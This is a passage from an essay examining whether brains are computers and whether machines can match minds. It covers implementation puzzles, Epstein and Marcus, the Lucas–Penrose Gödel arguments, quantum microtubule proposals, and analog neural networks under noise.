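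An object could still satisfy the definition trivially, but only if every part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. With as many parts as a brain has, the object would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Chalmers wanted a definition that would exclude even these impossible objects, but he left the problem open.

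Chalmers's reply answers the example of the wall, but not that of the circuit that computes both "and" and "or". He accepted that one object can implement several automata, and that people choose which of them to talk about. But once they have chosen, whether the object fits the description is a matter of fact, and no consistent set of labels will turn that circuit into a word processor. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir sees a remaining problem for anyone who holds that the right computation is enough to produce a mind. If one system implements several automata at once, each the right kind for a different mind, it is unclear which mind the system has.

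The computer scientist Mark Bishop defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002). He argued that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a given program. He did not think that what would have happened under other inputs could make the difference. This has some force for consciousness, because it is odd to suppose that what someone feels now depends on brain connections that are not in use. Chalmers also mentions this puzzle but leaves it for another occasion. For intelligence, the other inputs clearly matter, since a calculator that shows 4 whichever keys we press gives the right answer to 2 + 2 but cannot add.

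### Computing without digits

Even the lamp passes Chalmers's test for an automaton with two states, so passing the test does not make something a computer in any interesting sense. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini looks for a narrower definition in how mechanisms work. In a discussion of his post *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), he describes neural computation as transforming signals by rules that depend only on features other materials could also have, such as frequency and timing. A stomach also transforms what enters it, but digestion depends on the chemistry of food, so a stomach could not digest electrical pulses, whatever their timing. Biologists can study an organ to find out whether it computes in Piccinini's sense.

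The theory that this mechanism is digital began in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts applied Turing's idea of computation to the brain. They treated each neuron as a unit that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such units can carry out any logical operation. In *Computation vs Information Processing*, Piccinini and Scarantino credit them with a large influence on computer design, AI and psychology.

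Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar rejected the digital theory in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013). They argued that a train of spikes consists of separate events, but its rate can vary continuously. It is therefore neither the string of digits that digital computation needs nor the continuous signal that analog computation needs. They concluded that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation and needs its own mathematical theory. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini reports that informed writers now more or less agree that neural computation is not, in general, digital. Many people who think the brain computes therefore accept Dyson's first premise.

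Corey Maley, another philosopher of computation, thinks the brain is probably an analog computer. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, says a computer must contain representations and a mechanism that responds only to the property that does the representing. A digital machine could represent the number 86 with a row of eight high and low voltages, following the binary form 01010110, while an analog machine could use a single voltage of 86 volts. In both machines, changing these voltages can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not.

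Maley's biological example is a moth escaping from a bat. The louder the bat's call, the more often the moth's ear produces spikes. The moth steers away from the sound when the spike rate is low, and makes sudden, erratic movements or closes its wings completely when the rate is high. The rate represents how near the bat is, and the circuits that control the wings respond to it.

This suggests an answer to Searle's question about who reads the symbols. The moth's wing circuits use the signal, so no little person has to interpret it. Searle could reply that the circuits respond only to electrical and chemical events, and that "represents" is our description of them. But the two sides could then agree on everything that happens in the moth and disagree only about whether to call it representation.

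Bishop and Nasuto (2026) object to accounts like these in *From Maps to Metabolism*, arguing that someone still has to decide how to divide a mechanism into states, where its boundaries lie and how to map its states onto a computation. They add that if different mechanisms can perform the same computation, the computation is an abstract type, and someone must judge which mechanisms belong to it. Yet anatomists also have to decide where a heart ends and a blood vessel begins, and whether the heart pumps doesn't depend on their decision. The objection is more serious for the claim that computation alone produces consciousness, which is what Bishop and Nasuto mainly want to refute.

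### Epstein's dollar bill and baseball

Searle's argument was about definitions, but the psychologist Robert Epstein, a former editor-in-chief of *Psychology Today*, made a much more sweeping claim about what is in the head. In *The empty brain*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon, Epstein (2016) says that people are not born with information, rules, algorithms or memories, and never develop them. He argues that organisms, unlike computers, do not store or retrieve symbols.

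He regards the computer as the latest in a series of bad metaphors. People once explained the mind as a spirit breathed into clay, then in terms of flowing fluids, springs and gears, and the telegraph. This history is a good reason for caution, but comparisons with machines sometimes turn out to be literally true, as when people compared the heart to a pump.

Epstein supports his view with a classroom exercise. He asks a student to draw a dollar bill on the board from memory, in as much detail as possible, then covers the drawing and asks for another with a real bill in view. The drawing from memory is always much worse, although the student has seen thousands of dollar bills. Epstein infers that the student's brain stores no representation of the bill.

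The exercise shows that the student has no detailed copy of a dollar bill in her brain, but not that she has stored nothing, since a person who had never seen one could not have drawn even the bad version. Epstein accepts that seeing dollar bills changed her brain in an orderly way that lets her see one again in her mind, to some extent. Many scientists would call such a change a memory, and it is roughly how artificial neural networks learn. A network trained on photographs of cats can draw a new cat without looking up a photograph, because training has changed the strengths of its connections. The network runs on a digital computer, so a digital computer can learn in the way that Epstein thinks distinguishes us from computers.

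Epstein's other main example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. The psychologist Michael McBeath and his colleagues proposed in 1995 that the player runs so that the ball seems to move in a straight line against the background, which brings the player to the ball. Epstein calls this method "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". It is simpler than the account he rejects, in which the player estimates the force and angle of the hit, builds an internal model of the ball's path, and uses the model to work out where to run.

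McBeath's account makes the internal model unnecessary, which counts against one theory of how people catch. But an engineer could easily program a robot to use the same method. Many times a second, the program would measure how far the ball's image had drifted from the line and steer the robot to reduce the drift. That is a short algorithm, and a computer could run it even if the player isn't following it step by step.

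A steam engine's governor shows how both things can be true. When the engine runs too fast, spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. The governor does not follow a list of steps, but a digital controller can do the same job by measuring the speed and calculating where to set the valve. The neuroscientist Romain Brette uses the governor to argue that feedback is not in general an algorithm. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), he says the same of the standard equations for a neuron's voltage, which date from 1952. An algorithm can simulate them, he writes, but a real neuron does not change its voltage by working through the algorithm's steps.

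Epstein also accuses his opponents of bad logic. He says they argue that all computers can behave intelligently and all computers process information, so everything that behaves intelligently must process information. He is right that the inference is invalid, though it is hard to find anyone who relies on it. But he calls both premises reasonable, including that "all computers are capable of behaving intelligently", so his essay can hardly serve as an argument against intelligent machines.

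### Marcus's defence

A year before Epstein's essay, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then at New York University, defended the opposite view in the *New York Times*. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (Marcus, 2015) begins with a similar list of failed comparisons, including Descartes's hydraulic pump and Freud's steam engine. Marcus thought critics had a particular machine in mind, one that loads a program into memory and executes it one step at a time. He agreed that the brain doesn't work that way, but pointed out that there are many other ways to build a computer.

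Critics often say that brains do many things at once while computers do one thing after another. Marcus answered that computers have long done several things at once, and increasingly do so. To the objection that brains are analog and computers digital, he replied that most early computers were analog, and that nobody yet knew which description fits the brain. Critics also object that computers have no emotions. Marcus agreed that they had none, but he saw no reason why computation should not produce them, since the parts of the brain that regulate emotion seem to work much as the others do, by transmitting signals and turning inputs into outputs.

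These replies answer the objections, but Marcus's own case that the brain is a computer is weaker. Turning inputs into outputs isn't enough to make something a computer, since a stomach does that too. His description of the brain as a machine that processes information in lawful ways needs a definition like Piccinini's or Maley's to make it precise. Marcus admitted that the question is "partly a matter of definition" and thought the idea should be judged by the research it leads to.

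With two colleagues, he had suggested starting from the field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that engineers can configure for different jobs. One block might do arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. The brain might likewise combine a set of basic operations, such as putting items in sequence or passing information from one region to another. Researchers could then explain behaviour in terms of these operations, and the operations in terms of neurons, instead of going from neurons to behaviour in one step. Epstein thought that half a century of treating the brain as a computer had produced few insights, if any. But he also reports that when he challenged researchers at a leading institute to explain intelligent behaviour without that idea, they still had nothing to offer months later.

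### Two meanings of "computer"

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both brains and AI, argued in 2022 that the dispute is about what "computer" means. Many people who reject the comparison use the word for a manufactured device that processes data in sequence and keeps it in a separate memory, which does not describe a brain. Richards and Lillicrap say computer scientists use it for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function. By that definition the brain is literally a computer, since a person with enough paper and time could carry out any program by hand. This account fits Epstein and Marcus well, because Epstein denies that we have files, bytes and memory registers, which Marcus never said we had.

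Brette objected that the words "in theory" hide the difficulty. Someone could in theory build a circuit for any computable function from a large enough heap of electronic components, but the heap would become a computer only if we added machinery that arranges the components according to a user's instructions. For Brette, a computer is something that can be programmed, and brains cannot be programmed. A cat can learn, but it cannot program itself to play chess, even if someone able to rewire its neurons could make it play. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield did believe that the brain is literally a computer, but only because he also believed that a separate mind programs it.

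Brette (2026), in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, argues that evolution is not the brain's programmer, because a programmer writes instructions with a goal in view and natural selection has no goals. The genome also contains no map of the brain's connections that evolution could edit one by one. He adds that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer. Four years earlier, he had allowed that an educated person who carries out instructions might be one in a trivial sense. The earlier view seems better, since carrying out instructions was the job of Turing's clerks.

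Maley rejects both definitions because a slide rule has no software and cannot compute every computable function, yet people computed with slide rules for centuries. Unlike Richards and Lillicrap, he does not think the choice of definition settles the matter. On his definition, neuroscientists would show that the brain does not compute if they found that it has no representations, or that its mechanisms do not respond to them in the right way. So the dispute is partly a factual one about how brains work.

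### What follows for machines

Searle's argument applies to manufactured computers as much as to brains. On his view, a chess computer contains no symbols apart from those that people read into it, but it can still win. A high voltage that opens a valve will open it whether or not anyone regards the voltage as a 1. If computation exists only for observers, then a machine that designs weapons or runs a company computes only for observers too, but its effects on the world would be no smaller. Bishop and Nasuto likewise deny that an ordinary robot understands anything or is a genuine agent, but they accept that its behaviour is real. A robot could endanger people through its behaviour even if it understood nothing.

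The dispute matters more for attempts to copy brains. If the mind were a program that the brain runs, engineers might be able to extract it and ignore most of the biology, just as we can move a word processor to a new computer without copying the old one's chips. Brette argues that brains have no such division between software and hardware. Synapses change, but so does everything else in a living cell, and no designer kept the parts that matter for thought separate from the rest. *Brains beyond computers* (Brette, 2026) stresses that organisms were never engineered, and that this affects how their neurons work and interact. If he is right, an emulation may have to include much more biological detail than a wiring diagram.

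Epstein counts 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 100 trillion connections between them, and more than 1,000 proteins at each connection point. He adds that a snapshot of all this might mean nothing without the person's body or life history. A simulation might indeed have to include a body. The life history is less of a problem, because past events can affect what a brain does now only through the traces they have left in the brain, the body or the surroundings. Epstein concludes that nobody will ever upload a mind and that we need not fear a human mind running amok in cyberspace. His reasons show that copying a mind would be extremely hard, but not that it is impossible, and they do not apply to a machine that isn't a copy of anyone's mind.

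Some critics do make claims about what machines can do. *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (Matassi, Martinez and Mishra, 2023) introduces a collection that includes the papers by Brette and by Richards and Lillicrap. It reports that three of the other papers credit the human mind with properties that no machine can imitate, while a fourth is optimistic that machines can imitate people. The editors themselves thought that the performance of brains and computers might soon become indistinguishable. If machines could never match people, that would limit superintelligence, but defenders of this claim would have to identify something that people can do and no program can.

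## Lucas and Penrose: the argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that for every machine there is an arithmetical truth that a person can recognise but the machine cannot produce. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar conclusion in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and also proposed how a brain might do what no computer can. Both men based their arguments on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

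### Gödel's sentence

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. Checking a proof in such a system takes no judgement, so a computer can do it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything it can express, including 0 = 1.

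Under Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

To construct one, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, much as Turing later numbered his tables. "Formula 500 has no proof" then becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. Take the formula "If the number __ is written in the blank of the formula with that number, the result has no proof." Suppose this formula's own number is 1,000, though the real one would be enormous. If we write 1,000 in the blank, we get a sentence about the result of writing 1,000 in the blank of formula 1,000. That result is the sentence itself, so the sentence means that it has no proof. Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence, or G.

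Checking a proof is arithmetic once proofs have numbers, so if the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which is what G means, so G is true.

The reasoning is sound, though Lucas admitted that it leaves people feeling there must be a catch. But the result is easy to overstate. G is unprovable only in the system it was made for. We can add G as an axiom to get a larger system that proves it in one line, though the larger system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

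### Lucas's argument

Lucas applied the theorem to machines in five steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we write these down as axioms and rules, we get a formal system whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the Gödel sentence of that system.
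3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same applies to any other machine, so mathematical insight is not computable.

The obvious reply is to build G into the machine, but Lucas answered that this makes a second machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. A programmer could add a routine that produces Gödel sentences for ever, but the routine is a finite rule, so the system that includes it also has a Gödel sentence. Turing had objected in 1950 that someone who finds a question one machine can't answer has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent moves first, by naming a particular machine that is supposed to do everything a mind can. Lucas then only has to find one thing a mind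 can do that the machine can't.

Lucas allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question that defeats them "rather niggling, even trivial". So even if every step of his argument were right, it would not rule out a superintelligence. Turing had suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might start to have ideas of its own. Lucas replied that it would then no longer be a machine in the sense he meant. This definition saves his argument, but it doesn't make the device any less dangerous.

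### What a machine can prove about its own Gödel sentence

The third step is the weakest. Gödel's proof establishes only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove this too. The proof uses only facts about which strings of symbols follow from which, and Gödel's numbering turns these into facts of arithmetic. Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if F is consistent, then G is true" for any formal system F that contains those axioms. F can therefore prove it as well, so a machine running F can follow Gödel's reasoning as far as Lucas can.

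To go further and assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency, so the person has an advantage only if she can find it out in some other way. She often can with familiar systems. For example, mathematicians have proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using principles from outside it. But a machine with stronger axioms, such as the usual axioms of set theory, can prove this too.

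In Lucas's game, however, the system is supposed to describe all of the person's mathematical ability. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that such a system might be too complex for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. Suppose a neuroscientist gave Lucas a program of a hundred billion lines and told him that it reproduced his mathematical judgement. Lucas could prove that if the program is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and so could the program. But he could not tell by reading it that it would never contradict itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. But a machine could have helpers too, and might learn from them what it could not prove by itself.

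Lucas had seen the problem in 1961. He conceded that we can call the machine consistent only "provided we are", and that the second theorem seems to stop us from establishing our own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes rather than policy. A truly inconsistent system would assert anything, but people who notice a contradiction in their views take something back. He thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds like these.

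A machine could behave in the same way. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed one that would provisionally adopt unproved statements and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method still applies to it. But the sentence this method produces is certain to be true only if the machine's beliefs are consistent, and nobody can guarantee that for a thinker that learns from its mistakes. Lucas has no proof of G either, and if informal confidence is enough for him to assert it, the machine can have that confidence too.

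C. H. Whiteley, another philosopher, pointed out in 1962 that people have similar blind spots, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. We would not conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) proves general theorems which imply that the arithmetic Lucas credits to the mind is inconsistent.

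Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions to equations. The logician Koellner stresses that Gödel did not argue that his theorems show the mind cannot be mechanised. Lucas believed Gödel rejected the possibility that such problems exist, but anyone who thinks minds are machines can accept it.

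### Penrose's first argument

Penrose's 1989 version used Turing's result about programs that never stop. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective he first presented in 1990, Lucas (2003) agrees that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines. The argument in *Shadows of the Mind* runs as follows.

Suppose mathematicians use an algorithm, A, to establish that programs run for ever. Given a program and an input, A stops only if the program would never stop on that input. As in the proof about the halting problem, we can write a program, K, that takes the text of any program and simply runs A to check whether that program would run for ever on its own text. We then give K its own text. If A stopped, K would stop too, and A would have been wrong about K. So if A is reliable, neither A nor K ever stops. We have therefore established that K runs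 for ever on its own text, which A cannot establish.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians are not using a "knowably sound algorithm", where "sound" means that everything the algorithm establishes is true. David Chalmers agreed, but pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that our reasoning may still follow a sound algorithm that we cannot recognise as sound.

Penrose thought this implausible because, if a formal system described our reasoning, its axioms would seem true to us and its rules valid, so we could see that it was sound. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a brain would take in a statement, process it, and output "yes" or "no", rather than look like a list of axioms and rules. A theorem by the logician William Craig guarantees that some system of axioms and rules gives the same results, but one of its "rules" might be as complicated as the whole brain process.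 Every line of a published proof can be obvious even if nobody understands the brain process that found it.

Penrose (1996) answered that natural selection could hardly have produced such an algorithm. It would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our remote ancestors never faced such questions. He thought selection had favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. However, a general ability could also be computable. Selection for planning, tracking animals and talking might have produced a procedure that also works on set theory, and Penrose's own account likewise treats the ability to do set theory as a side effect of selection for something else.

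### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Penrose regarded as the central one. He complained that only one of the nine people who commented on the book in the journal *Psyche*, Chalmers, had dealt with it. In outline:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof available to me. In short, I am F.
2. My methods are sound, so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
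3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just established that sentence with my own methods and the supposition that I am F, and F′ contains nothing more than these.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

This version doesn't require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. Chalmers thought it much better than the earlier arguments and at first found no decisive refutation. He eventually traced the contradiction to the second step, where I take it as certain that my own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, a fellow commentator, he showed that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction.

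Imagine a thinker that can do basic arithmetic, draw simple inferences and tell what it believes, and that is certain it never believes a contradiction. By Gödel's method we can construct a sentence, S, that means "I do not believe S." The thinker can now reason as follows:

1. If I believed S, I would believe that I don't believe S, because that is what S means.
2. I would also know that I do believe S, so I would believe a contradiction.
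3. I never believe a contradiction, so I don't believe S.
4. That is what S means, so S is true.

The thinker now believes S, and by its own first two steps it believes a contradiction. This reasoning does not depend on the thinker being a computer. Penrose blamed his contradiction on the assumption that a formal system captures his reasoning, but certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without that assumption. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

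Penrose replied that the trouble disappears if the thinker asserts only claims of the form "this program never stops", because S does not have this form. He described an imaginary non-computational thinker that asserts all the true claims of this kind and no false ones, and can privately reflect that it is always right. The example shows that some conceivable thinkers could trust themselves without contradiction. But Penrose also needs human mathematicians to be entitled to this trust, and the example does not show that they are.

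If a robot that runs F goes through Penrose's six steps, it will wrongly conclude that it is not F. A person who reaches the same conclusion about herself cannot tell from the steps whether she is making the same mistake. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue with a robot mathematician that goes mad after deciding that only God could have given it its algorithm. Penrose meant the story to show that no such robot is possible, but it could equally show that the robot was too sure of itself.

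Penrose defended the certainty of mathematical reasoning by distinguishing its ideal form from the mistakes of particular mathematicians, which others can correct. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose considered this error correctable, and warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding" would collapse. But someone can doubt the most speculative parts of set theory without doubting ordinary calculation. Feferman reports that all the mathematics used in science can apparently be justified on the basis of Peano arithmetic, so a mistake in those parts of set theory would not undermine physics.

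### Insight and the AI proofs

Feferman found the computer model extremely implausible, but thought that Gödel's theorem did nothing to support his view. He based it instead on how mathematicians find proofs. They use rules of thumb, insight and inspiration rather than going through all possible proofs one by one, and Feferman thought that machines could not share the understanding this involves.

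AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. This doesn't affect the logic of the Gödel argument, because a consistent program that proves theorems still has a Gödel sentence it can't prove, but it removes the evidence that made the argument's conclusion plausible. In 1996 Penrose did not believe that AI could lead to a robot that does mathematics intelligently. When a commentator raised the challenge of naming things that people do more efficiently than robots, Penrose suggested anything in which understanding is important. Finding a proof that the best mathematicians had failed to find would have been an excellent example. A defender can reply that the programs find proofs without understanding them, but then finding proofs does not require the non-computable kind of understanding.

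The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person says or writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose answered that a stored list of replies to every possible question would be impossibly large, and that whoever wrote the list would need to understand the answers. This is a good reply to the proposal of a stored list, but it does not apply to a program that finds a proof nobody knew.

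### Quantum collapse in the brain

If understanding is not computable, some physical process in the brain is not computable either, and the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. Ordinary quantum effects would not provide such a process, since a quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore looked to a theory that nobody had yet found.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of different states, such as two different positions. A measurement finds it in only one of them. In the standard theory, the outcome is random, with known probabilities. Penrose proposed that a superposition also collapses to one state without any measurement once the positions of the masses in its states differ enough, because each arrangement of mass bends space and time differently. He suggested that which outcome occurs may follow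 a rule that no algorithm can reproduce.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Tubulin, the protein they are made of, can switch between shapes. On their account, tubulin molecules in thousands of neurons enter a superposition together, and its collapse changes the strengths of many synapses at once. Penrose acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for the microtubule activity the proposal needs. He also called it a fundamental problem to explain how a superposition could pass from one neuron to another.

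The physicist Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such superpositions could last. Decoherence is the loss of a superposition through contact with the surroundings. A molecule that bounces off an ion, for example, carries away information about where the ion was. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would each be both inside and outside its membrane, in positions roughly ten billionths of a metre apart. A single collision is enough to destroy an ion's superposition, and collisions are constant in a warm, wet brain.

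Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, disputed Tegmark's assumptions about microtubules. They argued that metabolic energy could keep the surrounding water in an orderly state, protecting the superposition much as a laser's power supply does at room temperature, and that a gel around the tubes could protect it for longer still. *Quantum Models of Mind* then repeated the calculation with a different figure for the distribution of charge in tubulin, and got a time much closer to Tegmark's:

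| Process | Source | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Superposition in a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Superposition in a microtubule, recalculated | *Quantum Models of Mind* | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Superposition in a microtubule, revised assumptions | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with a protective gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
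| Brain processes involved in thought | Tegmark | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

By Tegmark's figures, a superposition in a microtubule ends at least ten billion times too soon to matter for thought. Only the estimate that includes the gel has it lasting long enough to match the slower brain processes. All these numbers are calculations, and they depend heavily on conditions inside a living neuron.

Even a superposition that lasted a tenth of a second would show only that quantum effects could play a part in thought. It would not show that their outcomes are non-computable, which is Penrose's main claim. If brains did use a non-computable process, engineers might learn to build machines that use it too.

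### Would the argument apply to a fruit fly?

To apply to a fly, Lucas's argument requires a sentence that the fly can see to be true but its simulation cannot prove. Flies do not prove theorems, and there is no reason to think that they see the truth of any sentence. Gödel's theorem also does not apply to every system that deals with numbers. For instance, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms.

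The philosopher David Coder made a similar point against Lucas in *Gödel's Theorem and Mechanism* (Coder, 2003; first published in 1969). He argued that the theorem could prove at most that not all minds are machines, since many people cannot follow Gödel's proof. Lucas replied that it is merely more obvious that people who can follow the proof are not machines. His reply is reasonable for human beings, who have much the same kind of brain and could often learn the proof, but it does not extend to insects.

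Penrose's physical proposal could extend to flies, because their neurons also contain microtubules. He thought that some of the ingredients of consciousness must be present in single cells, and found it hard to explain the sophisticated behaviour of cells by classical physics. But he wrote that he could argue for non-computable ingredients only in the case of understanding. For flies, then, the proposal is a conjecture about biology that Gödel's theorem does not support.

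The argument therefore does not support Dyson's example. If it were sound, we would expect machines to match the behaviour of flies long before they could do original mathematics, since only the mathematics would be beyond computation, but so far the original mathematics has come first.

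## Analog computation: can a digital machine reproduce a continuous, noisy brain?

Penrose looked for a non-computable process in a theory of physics that nobody has yet found. A simpler objection to simulating brains needs no new physics. The voltages in nerve cells vary continuously, but a digital computer stores each value with a limited number of digits, so any simulation of a brain loses some detail. The objection succeeds only if the missing detail affects what the brain does.

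### Pulses, voltages and chemicals

John von Neumann, who helped design the first stored-program computers, compared them with nerve cells in his book *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958, a year after his death. Like McCulloch and Pitts, he began by treating each neuron as a unit that either sends a pulse or doesn't, which made the nervous system look digital.

He then gave reasons to doubt this description. Many neurons have a large number of synapses, and whether they fire may depend on where the pulses arrive as well as how many arrive. The pulses don't have to arrive at exactly the same time, and their effects fade gradually. Neurons also signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, as in the ear of Maley's moth.

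Von Neumann thought this frequency code was accurate to only two or three decimal digits, while the computers of his day worked with ten or twelve. But the code is reliable, because if a neuron drops one pulse in a hundred, the frequency changes by 1%, whereas one wrong digit can turn a number in a computer into nonsense. He also pointed out that signals change form as they travel. Pulses make a muscle contract, which is a continuous movement, and receptors in the body sense the movement and send new pulses. He concluded that the system might be a mixture of digital and analog.

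A more recent review, *From Analog to Digital Computing* (2022), concludes that the mammalian brain works as an analog device, not a digital computer. It also explains that digital computers are made of continuous parts. The voltage in a transistor can take many values and fluctuates with heat. Engineers make each circuit switch quickly between two widely separated voltage ranges and add error correction, so the fluctuations rarely turn a 0 into a 1. A neuron switches in a similar way when it fires a spike, but not while its voltage is building up to the spike.

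### Networks with infinitely precise weights

The strongest theoretical result in favour of analog computation is about artificial neural networks. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994) that a network of fixed size can do things no Turing machine can, if its connection strengths, or weights, are exact real numbers.

Each unit in their network holds a number between 0 and 1. At each time step, it multiplies the inputs and the other units' values by fixed weights and adds up the results and a constant. If the total is below 0 it becomes 0, and if it is above 1 it becomes 1. The network's inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s. If every weight is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 3/7, the network can compute only what a Turing machine can. A single irrational weight, whose digits go on for ever without repeating, can be enough to let the network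 compute things a Turing machine cannot.

The extra power comes from a weight whose digits store an endless table of answers. Suppose we number all computer programs and choose a weight whose first decimal digit is 1 if program 1 eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. The second digit does the same for program 2, and so on. If the weight begins 0.1011, multiplying it by 10 gives 1.011, so program 1 stops. Removing the 1 and multiplying by 10 again gives 0.11, so program 2 runs for ever. By repeating these steps, the network could solve the halting problem.

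Siegelmann and Sontag's more elaborate weight stores a complete logic circuit for each possible input length, written in base 9 with only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Leaving out the odd digits creates gaps between the possible values, so the units never have to distinguish nearly equal numbers. About 1,000 units are enough to find the right circuit and run it. Networks of this kind can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including uncomputable ones, if given time that grows exponentially with input length.

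The proof is sound, but the weight must already contain the answers. No algorithm can produce its digits, so somebody would have to know them already, or they would have to occur in nature by chance. A weight of π/4 would not help, because its digits are computable. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, measure the information in a weight by the length of the shortest program that generates its digits. They describe an infinite series of levels, with networks becoming more powerful as their weights contain more of this information.

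To store a hundredth decimal digit, the weight must also be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁰⁰. If the strength of a synapse depends on how many molecules it contains, adding a single molecule would change it by far more than that. Siegelmann and Sontag suggested that their work might answer Penrose's challenge, but conceded that it might be irrelevant to human thought, because researchers often take neurons to be low-precision devices. They added that the limit on precision might apply only to observers, not to what happens inside the system.

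Even if that is so, another of their results supports the digital side. For a computation of T steps, the network gives the same output if we cut off its weights and values after a number of binary digits proportional to T. A digital computer with the right digits could therefore reproduce any run of limited length, even one lasting a human lifetime. The network can compute more than a Turing machine only because it uses the same weights for inputs of every length.

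### How noise removes the advantage

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied analog machines in which noise shifts the state at random after every step. They proved that if the machine's answer must be right more often than a coin toss by some fixed margin, even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces the machine to a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no tape. This is true even if the machine has exact real-number weights and unlimited time, and it applies to networks of spiking neurons too. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* extends the result to a very broad class of noisy machines.

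A voltage between 0 and 1 has infinitely many exact values, but if noise keeps moving it by about 0.01, later steps can't reliably depend on much finer differences. Only about a hundred values are then usable. A network of many units has an enormous but finite number of usable states, and the distant digits of a weight no longer affect the output. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) points out that limiting the precision directly has the same effect.

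Finite automata have limits. For example, none can check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, because a long enough text can have more open brackets than the automaton has states to count them. But a laptop also has limited memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton too. The theorem therefore rules out the brain's supposed advantage over digital computers, but it doesn't imply that the brain is weaker than they are.

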